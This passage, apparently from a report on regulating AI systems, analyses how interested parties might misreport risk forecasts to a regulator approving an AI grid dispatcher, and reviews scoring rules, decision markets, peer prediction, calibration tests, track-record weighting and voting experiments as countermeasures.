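All the payments so far, apart from Cowgill's liability charge, depend on the assumption that the regulator learns the outcome whatever it decides. Boutilier makes this assumption explicitly, and it is true in his example, because the weather can be observed wherever the mayor holds the ceremony. It is often false in a safety check, where the parties forecast what will happen if the AI system runs. If the gas-plant owner's report of 0.0046 gets the policy rejected, nobody finds out how the dispatcher would have performed, so the regulator can't score the report. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the same point about markets in which traders bet on the effects of a decision. If the decision isn't carried out, the organisers cancel the bets, so manipulation costs nothing.

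The £49 billion therefore doesn't deter him if he can be sure of blocking the policy. He pays only if he tries and fails, which gives him a reason to exaggerate further, past the 0.005 that guarantees a rejection under the linear pool.

Forcing a policy through differs from blocking one because the policy then runs and produces evidence. If the true risk is 0.01, an accident will probably take decades to occur, but the wind-farm owner still faces some chance of exposure. Any penalty based on outcomes therefore falls more heavily on parties that understate harm than on those that overstate it. A regulator might welcome this bias towards caution, but it also lets a party that blocks everything keep a clean record.

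The regulator can still test some parts of a blocked model. It can score forecasts of frozen turbines and generators that fail to start, because those failures also happen under the present control room. It can't score a forecast of how likely the new dispatcher is to misjudge a storm, so a party that understands the problem will exaggerate that probability.

Payments could also depend on outcomes only when the policy runs. Cowgill notes that some schemes that elicit honest reports have this property. For the gas-plant owner, the regulator could promise £1,001,001 if it approves the policy and a year passes without a long outage. Since approval costs him £1 million, he would want it exactly when he believes the risk is below 0.001. But the scheme is sensitive to small errors about his stake. If approval really cost him £1,002,000, he would oppose the policy even if he thought it was perfectly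 safe. Adding a large fine after an outage would make the scheme less sensitive, but it would bring back the problem of fines that he can't pay.

### Running some rejected policies at random

Unobserved outcomes can corrupt forecasts even when nobody has an outside stake. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some decision markets, a neutral and fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose the regulator will adopt whichever of two dispatchers has the better forecast, and will pay a forecaster for improving the adopted dispatcher's previous forecast. The previous forecasts give the lean version an 89% chance of a year without faults and the reserve version 50%. The forecaster believes the true figures are 90% and 80%. If she reports both honestly, the regulator adopts the lean version, and she expects to earn almost nothing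 for moving its forecast from 89% to 90%. If she reports 70% for the lean version instead, the regulator adopts the reserve version, and under the quadratic score she expects to earn 900 times as much for moving its forecast from 50% to 80%.

Yiling Chen and co-authors found the condition that prevents this. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises their theorem, a decision market is strictly proper if and only if it chooses at random and gives every option some chance of being chosen. The regulator divides each score by the probability of choosing that option, so unlikely choices count for more. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a forecaster then expects the same payment as if each option had its own market and all the markets ran. Forecasters have to trust that the regulator will run an option that looks bad if it is drawn.

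In a safety check, this means sometimes running a policy that has failed the test. If the regulator does so 1% of the time and a rejected policy has a risk of 0.01, the expected harm is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit. That might be acceptable for a power dispatcher, especially in a small trial, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The payments also grow, because to deter the gas-plant owner the regulator has to multiply his score by 100 when a rejected policy runs. This raises the effective b to about £4.9 trillion for the quadratic score or £24 billion for the logarithmic one. Running rejected policies more often would reduce the payments but increase the expected harm.

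Random choice also does not remove an outside stake. It only reduces the owner's gain from blocking from £1 million to £990,000, so the regulator would still need Boutilier's deduction or an enormous score.

There are ways to avoid deliberate randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* uses sealed reports, so that nobody knows which decision their own report will lead to. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace a random choice. It can't under every-model consensus, where a party can always be sure of blocking, but it could under the median. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. One version gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every option by choosing, wherever possible, an option on which they disagree. A regulator using this version would run a policy because someone had disagreed with the others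 by calling it dangerous. Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to steer the decision for a better score, but a party with an outside stake still has a reason to steer it.

### Forecasting something that can be observed

The regulator can also ask for forecasts of something that it will observe whatever it decides. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suppose that the decision maker has a private signal about one of the options, such as a test result. The experts forecast this signal. The decision maker scores the forecasts against the signal, then combines them with it to pick the best option without randomness. In the paper's simulations, each signal is favourable with probability two-thirds if the option will succeed and one-third if it won't.

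For the dispatcher, the regulator could run a secret trial and ask the parties how often the system will let the voltage sag. Such minor faults can be observed even after a rejection, and they are common, which makes lies much cheaper to deter. Suppose the gas-plant owner has a stake of £1 million, believes that 10% of trials will show a sag, and has to claim 40% to block the policy. Deterring him then takes a b of about £11 million with the quadratic score or £4.4 million with the logarithmic one. Repeated trials would reduce the payment per trial further.

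Wang and Pfeiffer's experts care only about their rewards, which don't depend on the decision. The owner's profits do depend on it, so the score has to be large enough to outweigh them or come with a deduction. The parties can also dispute the link between the proxy and the harm. The owner can forecast the trial honestly and then argue that small sags are no evidence about the rare software fault that worries him. If the trial takes place in a simulator, the parties will argue about the simulator instead, since it is a world model that somebody has to write.

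If the decision maker has no signal of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profits in return for honest advice, and scoring the others against that expert's signal. This adviser must not collude with the others. In a safety check, the adviser's share would also have to exceed any stake it already has, so the regulator would probably need an outsider. In their third version, the decision maker gets the signal from two experts and checks their reports against each other, a technique called peer prediction.

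### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction was designed for questions whose answers never become public. It pays a party according to how well its report predicts somebody else's. Suppose two inspectors each receive one of Wang and Pfeiffer's signals about a policy that has an even chance of success. The probability that the other inspector's signal is favourable is 5/9 if an inspector's own signal is favourable and 4/9 if it is unfavourable. The regulator works out the forecast implied by her report and scores it against the other inspector's report. If the other is honest, a lie about the signal shifts her forecast by 1/9, so honesty pays best as long as she has no other interest. To deter a lie worth £1 million, b would have to be £81 million under the quadratic score.

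To do this, the regulator has to know what the inspectors believed before they received their signals. The Bayesian truth serum does not need this knowledge. It also asks each person to predict the others' answers, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) explain in *Peer Truth Serum* that the original versions of both methods assume participants share a common view of how they got their information. Their own method lets people respond to the same observation in different ways, but its main results still assume a common prior belief. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that markets that settle themselves without an observed outcome also need a common prior.

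Parties with rival world models start from different beliefs, so paying them to match each other's reports can reward misreporting. Suppose only the water company has found a fault, and it puts the risk at 0.01. If it expects the others to report 0.0001, it does best to report 0.0001 as well and keep quiet about the fault. The regulator would then not get the report it most needs.

Coordination is a more serious problem when parties share a stake. Faltings and colleagues assume that participants may lie but don't collude. Suppose the regulator simply pays two inspectors for agreeing. Honest inspectors agree 5/9 of the time, while two who have arranged to report a fault always agree. Two gas-plant owners could therefore block the policy and still collect the full payment for accuracy. They may not have to talk to each other, because if each expects the other to exaggerate out of shared interest,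 exaggerating becomes the best way to match.

Later versions make such schemes harder. Wang and Pfeiffer adopt one that compares reports across many similar tasks and penalises people who always give the same answer. This catches two owners who call every policy dangerous, but not two who condemn only the policies that would reduce demand for gas, because their answers vary between policies and still match. The regulator could score each owner against a party with the opposite interest, such as the wind-farm owner, but then honesty is the best reply only if the gas-plant owner expects the wind-farm owner to be honest.

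## Testing reported models against their track records

A regulator that can't pay a party enough to outweigh its stake may still have years of past predictions to compare. If the hospital's model forecast last winter's failures better than the wind-farm owner's did, the regulator has a reason to give it more weight. This works only to the extent that the track record is relevant to the disputed harm, and a party with a stake will try to steer the dispute toward questions the record can't settle.

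### Weighting models by their predictions

The regulator can use Bayes' rule to weight models by their track records. Each model starts with a prior weight, such as 0.2 if there are five parties with one model each. After every observation, the regulator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The regulator can then use these weights in a linear pool.

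Suppose the wind-farm owner's model gives a 2% chance that the turbines freeze on a cold night, the hospital's model gives 6%, and the two models start with equal weights. Each cold night with frozen turbines multiplies the odds in favour of the hospital's model by three, and each cold night without them multiplies those odds by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. If the turbines freeze on five of the next 100 cold nights, the odds reach about 4.6 to one, and the weight on the hospital's model rises from 50% to 82%. If that model puts the risk of a long outage at 0.8% and the owner's at 0.3%, the weighted average rises from 0.55% to 0.71%.

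The speed of this process depends on how far apart the predictions are. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that if one of two models is true, each independent observation adds a fixed amount, on average, to the log odds in favour of the true one. This amount is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models. A party that believes the true rate but reports the false one loses the same amount on average under a logarithmic score with b = 1.

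In the five-party example, the gas-plant owner claimed a harm rate of 0.0046 while believing 0.0001. If the lower rate is true, the divergence between the two is about 0.0041 per trial. Moving from even odds to 20 to one in favour of the lower rate takes ln 20, or about 3.0, so the regulator needs about 730 comparable trials on average. If a trial is one year of dispatch in one region, that means 730 years in one region, or a decade across 73 similar regions. Regions that run the same software through the same cold spells aren't independent trials, so the regulator would need more years or regions. A single outage multiplies the odds by 46 in favour of the false model, and offsetting it takes about 850 years without an outage. These calculations, like the other grid figures in this section, are original to this report.

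Parts of a model are much quicker to test. The gas-plant owner could reach 0.0046 by raising four probabilities from 10% to about 26% each. Telling 10% from 26% at the same odds takes about 37 trials, and a hospital can start its emergency generators 37 times in a few weeks. But the probability in the model is for a failed start during a severe cold spell, after a line failure, and a test on a mild afternoon may not reveal it.

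### Models that agree on everything observed

If two models make the same predictions about the data, no amount of that data can favor one over the other. Suppose the gas-plant owner copies the grid operator's model of demand, weather, lines and generators, and adds a fault in the new dispatcher that cuts off power to the hospital with a probability of 0.0046 a year. The dispatcher has never run, so both models give the same probability to every observation on record. Each update therefore multiplies their weights by the same number, and the ratio between the weights doesn't change.

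Bengio and colleagues describe a related case in which data can make things worse. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are correct, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If the recording fails, the data match the records rather than the actual harm, and weight tends to move towards the second theory, which is wrong. On the grid, this could happen if the party that keeps the outage log benefits from keeping it short.

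Copying can even make blocking easier. Suppose the operator's model predicts so well that the other three models lose nearly all their weight. The gas-plant owner's copy predicts equally well, so he and the operator each end up with half the weight. He now has to report only about 0.0019 to push the linear pool over the limit of 0.001, compared with 0.0046 when his weight was 0.2. He gained the extra weight through the operator's knowledge of the weather, but it also gives him more influence when he makes a claim about software.

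The regulator could refuse to let weight earned on one part of a model count towards another. That removes the advantage of copying, but the disputed part then has no record. Its weight depends entirely on the prior, which the parties will disagree about for the same reasons they disagree about the fault.

### A bound from the models that remain plausible

Bengio and colleagues accept that several theories may fit the data and ask how much harm is possible under those theories. They imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee's average can understate the danger, but its highest estimate can't. This is the same as every-model consensus, except that it excludes theories once the data make them implausible enough.

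The more general version doesn't assume that the observations are independent or that conditions stay the same. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the true theory has prior weight P and α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is then at least as high as the true probability.

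If five parties have equal prior weights and δ is 5%, α has to be just under 0.01. The wind-farm owner then can't force through a dangerous policy by understating its risk, provided another party has submitted the true model.

Testing models against their track records offers much less protection against blocking. If the gas-plant owner claims a rate of 0.0046 for something the regulator can observe, and the other four correctly report 0.0001, his model takes about 780 trials on average to drop out of the set. If he copies the operator's model and adds an untested fault, his model never drops out. A similar problem comes first on the paper's list of open problems. Simple theories that fit even an arbitrarily large dataset may treat harmless actions as harmful. In the paper, these theories arise by accident, but a party that wants to block can write one on purpose.

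In an experiment in the paper, the guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. A regulator would face the same trade-off in choosing α, and interested parties would argue for each end of the range.

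The follow-up work moves from a collection of theories to a single trained predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that an AI system without goals of its own estimate the harm from another system's actions and block any whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. In their design, the training data record most statements as claims that somebody made, and the predictor has to infer whether the claims are true. The gas-plant owner's model would enter the data as "the gas-plant owner reported 0.0046", and a predictor that had seen many interested parties exaggerate could discount it.

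The safety argument, however, requires that nobody has adversarially curated the data, and it doesn't cover cases where somebody has engineered the prior or the data collection to steer decisions towards harm. The guarantee is also relative to what can be inferred from the data, and the paper leaves open whether the data are enough to reveal the relevant hazards. Stakeholders who supply the models and keep the logs would be well placed to exploit both gaps.

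### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

Instead of weighting models, a regulator could set a test and ignore any party that fails it. The usual candidate is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, on the nights when it gives a 10% chance of frozen turbines, they freeze about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other figure it uses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the error as

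Σ (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p)/t,

where n(p) is the number of times the forecaster said p, ρ(p) is how often the event then happened, and t is the total number of forecasts.

A good score is weak evidence of knowledge. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate this with an easier test, which only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. A forecaster who knows nothing can say 100% whenever his past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they have been exactly right. Whatever happens next, his new forecast can't push the accumulated error further in the same direction, so the average error shrinks towards zero and he passes.

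Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass the full calibration test too, if he can randomise. Without randomness, an opponent could defeat him by predicting each forecast and making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50%. The proof in their 2011 review treats forecasting as a zero-sum game against nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy for choosing outcomes, he could calculate the chance of the next event, round it to the nearest step on a fine scale, and be nearly calibrated. Since he can do this against any strategy he knows, the minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. The result assumes a long series of forecasts, a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and outcomes that don't react to the random draw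 behind the current forecast.

Adding checks doesn't solve the problem. A regulator could demand calibration separately on odd and even nights, or on nights that follow a freeze. But Foster and Vohra's review describes a later theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, simultaneously pass every such check that a computer could carry out.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, generalised the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of periods and rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever process produces the data. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with the same high probability on every possible sequence. Choosing a process by lottery is itself a process, which a forecaster could honestly report, so a test that must pass every honest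 report cannot reliably reject the ignorant forecaster. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among tests that meet these conditions also meets them.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit, provided that the tests rarely reject the truth and that each rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. Shmaya proved a similar result for every test of period-by-period forecasts that meets a mild mathematical condition.

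A world model includes predictions for situations that never arise as well as a series of forecasts, and a regulator can use these additional predictions to guard against manipulation. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of complete theories that passes the true theory with probability one and that no random way of choosing theories can be sure of passing. Such a test has little practical value for a regulator with a deadline, because *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that if any theory is permitted, an ignorant expert can avoid rejection for any number of periods fixed in advance, whichever test the regulator uses.

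These theorems are worrying for anyone who hires forecasters, but somewhat less so for a safety check. The ignorant forecaster passes by letting past outcomes determine his forecasts, so he has little freedom to push a verdict the way he wants. The gas-plant owner poses a different problem because he knows the grid well.

### Slanted forecasts with a perfect record

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities, has a stake in the decisions, and must pass a calibration test to keep her influence. It proves that in the long run she can pass with any pattern of forecasts that results from merging truthful ones. For example, if the probability of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, she can forecast 60% and 40% and stay perfectly calibrated by mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions. She can't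 do this with forecasts of 100% and 0%, because she never knows for certain whether it will rain.

An interested party can gain a lot by merging nights with different risks into one forecast. Suppose the regulator orders the gas plant to stand by, at the wind-farm owner's expense, whenever the forecast chance of frozen turbines exceeds 5%. The true chance is 2% on half of all cold nights and 9% on the other half, so honest forecasts put the gas plant on standby half the time. If the gas-plant owner supplies the forecasts, he can say 5.5% every cold night. The turbines freeze on 5.5% of those nights, so he is perfectly calibrated, and he collects a standby payment for every one of them. The wind-farm owner could instead forecast 5% on all the safe nights and three-quarters of the risky ones, and 9% on the rest. He would also be perfectly calibrated, but the gas plant would stand by on only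 one cold night in eight.

The Brier score, which Foster and Hart recommend in *Calibeating* for judging forecasters, exposes some of this. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and it equals the calibration error plus a refinement term, which is lower when the forecasts better separate risky nights from safe ones. In the example, honest forecasts score 0.0508 and a constant forecast of 5.5% scores 0.0520. Despite this small difference, the Bayesian odds between the two sets of forecasts would reach 20 to one after about 240 cold nights on average.

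The regulator should choose the score before it sees the forecasts, because a party that can influence the choice after the event may be able to determine which forecaster wins. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that good calibration under the quadratic score carries over to every bounded proper score, but refinement doesn't carry over in the same way. In their example, one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters does at least as well as the other under the quadratic score but worse under another proper score.

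Foster and Hart's earlier paper also contains a method that a regulator could use to correct the forecasts of a party that always exaggerates by the same amount. It replaces each forecast with how often the event has happened so far when the party gave that forecast. If the turbines have frozen 0.8% of the time when the hospital forecast 2%, the regulator reads the hospital's 2% as 0.8%. The correction needs many outcomes for every figure the hospital uses, so it works for frozen turbines but not for outages that happen once in a thousand years.

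### Comparing the parties with one another

A party with a poor refinement score may be hiding what it knows, or it may not know which nights are risky. The regulator can find out more if another party does know. In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test called cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster separately on the occasions when the others gave particular forecasts. Suppose the hospital honestly says 2% or 9% while the gas-plant owner says 5.5% every night. On the nights when the hospital says 2%, the turbines freeze about 2% of the time, so the hospital passes and the gas-plant owner fails.

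According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass the test in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one can pass only for a topologically small set of processes. But the test requires a lot of data. If five parties each use ten different figures, there are 100,000 possible combinations, most of which will never occur in a regulator's lifetime.

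Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's test, also from 2008, requires less. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes it as comparing two experts by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one expert's forecasts gave to the whole record divided by the probability that the other's gave to it. This is the Bayesian odds without the prior. If one expert reports the true probabilities, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in the other's favor is at most one in 20, whatever the other forecasts. This follows from the same mathematics that keeps the true theory in Bengio and colleagues' plausible set.

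Both tests rely on at least one informed party being honest. If the only two parties that understand turbines both want the policy rejected, comparing them shows only which one slants its forecasts less. Neither test can distinguish between parties whose forecasts agree on every observed outcome.

The regulator can also restrict the models that parties may submit. The theorems about ignorant forecasters require the test to be fair to every conceivable process. If the regulator knows that the turbines freeze independently with the same probability every cold night, a few winters of data will reveal that probability, and anyone who reports a different one will fail. But as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, a tester who knows that much can learn the process from the data without the expert. In a safety check, the regulator most needs the parties' knowledge where no such restriction is safe.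 Requiring everyone to use the same equations and argue only over a list of parameters would prevent the gas-plant owner from inventing a software fault, but it would also prevent the water company from reporting a real one.

### Spending a good record on one decision

All these tests reward accuracy over many forecasts, but a party may care about only one verdict. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this problem with a decision maker who can't tell whether an informed adviser shares her interests. An adviser with opposed interests can tell the truth while the stakes are low, because a good reputation makes a later lie more effective, and then deceive the decision maker once the stakes are high enough.

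If the gas-plant owner's standing with the regulator is worth £50,000 a year to him over the next ten years, he can lose at most £500,000 by lying, while blocking the dispatcher is worth £1 million. He may lose less, because a successful block leaves no outcome to score his report against. If the block fails and the dispatcher runs for a year without an outage, the odds against his figure of 0.0046 move by less than half a percent, so in most years he can lie about a rare harm without losing his reputation.

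Jain and Perchet's expert is more restrained because she cares about her average payoff over an infinite series of decisions and faces a heavy penalty whenever she fails the test. These assumptions fit a party that forecasts frozen turbines every night much better than one facing a single licensing decision.

### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model is a well-established way for engineers and risk analysts to weight experts by performance. Analysts ask each expert the questions that matter along with seed questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. The expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score is roughly the probability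 that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as this expert did. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that experts below a chosen threshold get no weight.

With 20 seed questions, an expert has a calibration score of 1 if one true value falls in the first of the expert's four ranges, nine in the second, nine in the third and one in the fourth. An overconfident expert with five true values in each range scores about 0.00014, and gets very little weight unless all the other experts do as badly.

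The evidence that performance weighting improves forecasts is decent but not conclusive. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that early comparisons judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. In a 2017 cross-validation, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on the product of calibration and information, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. That product is the method's own scoring formula, so the study answers the objection about reusing seed questions but not the one about scoring.

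The choice of seed questions also matters. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about the future over questions about the past, and questions from the same field as the disputed one, though it notes that these are harder to write. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator used past changes in food prices as seeds for forecasts of future changes. Twenty questions about the same cold winter also provide less information than twenty about different winters, because their answers are dependent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

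A party that plans to misreport one figure can answer every seed question honestly. If the gas-plant owner knows the grid best, he might earn a weight of 0.6, and he can then block the dispatcher by reporting about 0.0016. The weight correctly reflects his knowledge, but it also makes his misreport more dangerous. Hiding the seeds among the real questions would help if he couldn't tell them apart, but he can be sure that a question about an AI system that has never run isn't a seed, because no analyst knows the answer.

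### Quotas on extreme claims

In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein suggested a different restraint, which doesn't use outcomes. If a group has many similar decisions to make, the rule can link them by requiring each party's reports to have the frequencies that everyone expects beforehand. A party expected to feel strongly about one decision in ten can then claim to feel strongly about only one in ten, and has to choose which. With enough linked decisions, being as honest as this quota allows serves a party nearly as well as any other strategy. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) restates the mechanism and corrects a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness.

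Suppose the regulator will review 20 policies, and experience suggests that each has a 10% chance of being severely dangerous. The regulator could let each party label at most two of them severely dangerous. The gas-plant owner could then no longer give that label to every policy that would reduce demand for gas.

The quota hurts an honest party when it doesn't match the actual number of severe policies. With 20 independent policies, there is about a 32% chance that more than two are severe, and the hospital then has to leave a real danger unreported. On average, the quota blocks about a quarter of correct warnings. With 200 policies and a quota of 20, it blocks about 8%, because the actual share of severe policies tends to be closer to the expected share. AI licensing might never involve 200 comparable decisions, and a rule that forbids even 8% of correct warnings about catastrophes is hard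 to defend.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism is also about preferences, and it works by making parties save their strong claims for the decisions they care about most. This is a defect for a regulator that wants to know what parties believe. The gas-plant owner will use his two "severe" ratings on the policies that would cost him most, whether or not they are dangerous, and he can do so even with a poor track record. The quota stops him from blocking a third policy, but it doesn't restrain him at all if only one of the 20 matters to him.

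### Holding a party to its earlier model

A regulator could also require that the model a party submits in a dispute be the one that made its earlier predictions. Each party would file a copy before the reviews begin, and the verifier would run that copy. If the gas-plant owner wanted his model to contain four probabilities of 26% on the day of the decision, he would have to make predictions with them for years beforehand, and about 37 trials of each would expose him. This rule tests the model the verifier actually uses, whereas Cooke's seed questions test an expert, who can answer the next question differently.

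Of the three checks, this one does the most to stop a party from using the credibility of a good record to mislead the regulator, but an owner who plans ahead can still get around it. He can submit a model that is otherwise accurate but includes, from the first day, a false claim that any future AI dispatcher will have a serious fault. That claim doesn't affect the model's predictions about the present control room, so it can't hurt his record before it blocks the policy. The regulator could ask for models before anyone knows which AI systems will apply. That would stop the owner from tailoring the fault to one of them, but not from claiming that new control software fails in general.

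A model's past accuracy may also stop being relevant once the AI system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but human drivers may drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they get used to them. Similarly, a model that predicted the grid well under human control may predict it poorly once the AI system runs it, even if the model's author is honest.

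Honest parties need to be able to change their models. If the water company discovers a broken weather feed, a rule that holds it to last year's model would suppress information the regulator needs. A workable rule would let parties revise their models but keep the old versions running alongside, so that everyone could see which parts had changed and how much each change affected the verdict. The old model's track record would not count in favor of the revised parts, which the party would have to support with evidence that others can inspect. Such evidence is easy to provide for a broken weather feed, but for a rare fault in software that nobody has run, there may be nothing to inspect except the code.

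## Laboratory experiments on strategic reporting

Theorems show when a party could gain by misreporting, but not how many people would do it. Experiments can measure this because the experimenter assigns each participant's preferences and therefore knows what an honest report would be. In a typical design, each participant receives an ideal number, submits a report, and earns more the closer the group's result comes to that ideal.

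Most of these experiments study how people report their preferences rather than their beliefs. The results are still relevant to pooled forecasts, because a hospital that wants the pooled forecast to match its own belief is in the same position as a participant who wants the result to match an assigned number.

### Averages and medians

In an early experiment, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), participants voted on how much of a public good to provide, and the mean vote set the amount. Theories at the time disagreed about how much people would exaggerate. Misreporting was moderate, and the groups' results fell between the honest outcome and the fully strategic one.

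Later experiments that compared averages with medians found more exaggeration. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) worked with students in Milan (*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*), and Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) worked with students in Cyprus (*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*). Puppe and Rollmann (2021) gave participants in Karlsruhe the harder task of dividing a budget among three projects (*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*).

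| Experiment | Participants and task | Average pay | Reports under the average | Reports under the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 252 students in groups of 21; a number from 0 to 20; 25 rounds | €13 (averaging sessions) | 8.9% honest, 44.4% at the end of the scale nearer the ideal | 19.6% honest |
| Louis and colleagues | 135 students in groups of five; a number from 1 to 100; 80 rounds | €15.10 | 20.3 points from the ideal | 12.5 points from the ideal |
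| Puppe and Rollmann | 120 people in groups of five; 100 units for three projects; 24 rounds | €13.98 | 6.2% honest | 19.0% honest |

The Milan percentages count only votes that exactly matched the participant's ideal or the end of the scale. The averaging figures come from the 84 participants who knew how the others' ideals were distributed. Another 84, who didn't know this, exaggerated about as often.

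People exaggerated more under the average rule as they gained experience. In Milan, only about a quarter of votes were at the extremes during the first five rounds, when nobody saw the results, but the share rose once participants could see them. In Karlsruhe, when participants knew only their own ideals, honest votes fell from 21% in the first period to 2% in the fifth. Students in Milan who had taken a course in game theory were also more likely to vote strategically, so a company that hires consultants may exaggerate more readily than the typical participant.

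#### How close groups came to the prediction

In Cyprus, results under the average were 4.6 points from the predicted equilibrium and 8.5 points from what honest votes would have produced. Louis and colleagues also modeled the results of their averaging rules as a weighted mix of the two predictions, with 77% of the weight on the equilibrium and 23% on honest voting. However, the participants had a lot of help. They knew one another's ideals, watched the votes change in real time for at least 20 seconds, and could see on screen what each of them would earn. Louis and colleagues also chose sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results, so the size of the differences may not be typical.

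The Karlsruhe participants had no live display. When the average of the votes decided the result, about 36% of their votes matched the equilibrium exactly, but only 3% of group results did, because one deviation is enough to move an average. Participants did worst when the best vote was hard to find. In one set of ideals, the equilibrium required two of the five participants to vote for the extreme farther from their own ideal, and equilibrium votes fell to 11%.

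This matters for rare harms, where the best lie is usually not an extreme value. The hospital that wanted a pooled estimate of 0.8% had to report 3.2%, not 100%. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that people would find that figure unaided, although a party with access to the verifier could search for it.

#### Discarding the highest and lowest reports

Some sports discard each performance's highest and lowest scores so that a single judge can't swing the result. A third of the Cyprus participants used this rule, called a trimmed average. They exaggerated almost as much as under the plain average, with votes 19.5 points from their ideals, compared with 20.3.

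Trimming changes whose belief determines the result, though. When five parties all put the probability of harm below 20%, exaggeration moves the plain average to the highest of their beliefs, but applying Louis and colleagues' formula to the trimmed average gives the second highest. The gas-plant owner can't block the policy alone if the other four report 0.0001, because the rule discards his report. Two allies can still block it if both report slightly more than 0.0028. Like the median, the trimmed average discards a lone warning even when it is correct.

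#### Sound results from dishonest reports

An honest report is always a best choice under the ordinary median, but about 80% of the Milan votes under that rule did not exactly match the participant's ideal, and this share did not fall with experience. Most dishonest votes probably did little harm, since a participant whose ideal is well above the median can report almost any high number without changing the result. In Karlsruhe, 60% of votes under the median-based rule were best responses to honest votes from everyone else, though most of these were not honest. Some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others.

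Participants whose votes mattered were honest more often. In the Karlsruhe experiment, when everyone knew the others' ideals, 42% of votes by participants in the pivotal position were honest, compared with 19% of the rest. In the Cyprus experiment, the person with the middle ideal voted within three points of it on average, and results under the median rule were only 2.3 points from the outcome honest voting would have produced.

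A regulator could therefore get a sound verdict from the median even if many of the reports were false. But it couldn't safely use those reports to build track records or to find out which cause of harm the parties disagree about.

Puppe and Rollmann also had to deal with medians that don't add up, a problem that also arises with separate medians for icing and storms. Their rule takes the median for each project and scales the three medians to sum to 100. The same method would work for probabilities over a complete list of outcomes, but it can reward a lie. In one of their examples, a participant wants to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. If everyone is honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If this participant instead reports 35, 35 and 30, the third median falls to 30 while the other two stay at 10, and scaling then produces exactly 20, 20 and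 60.

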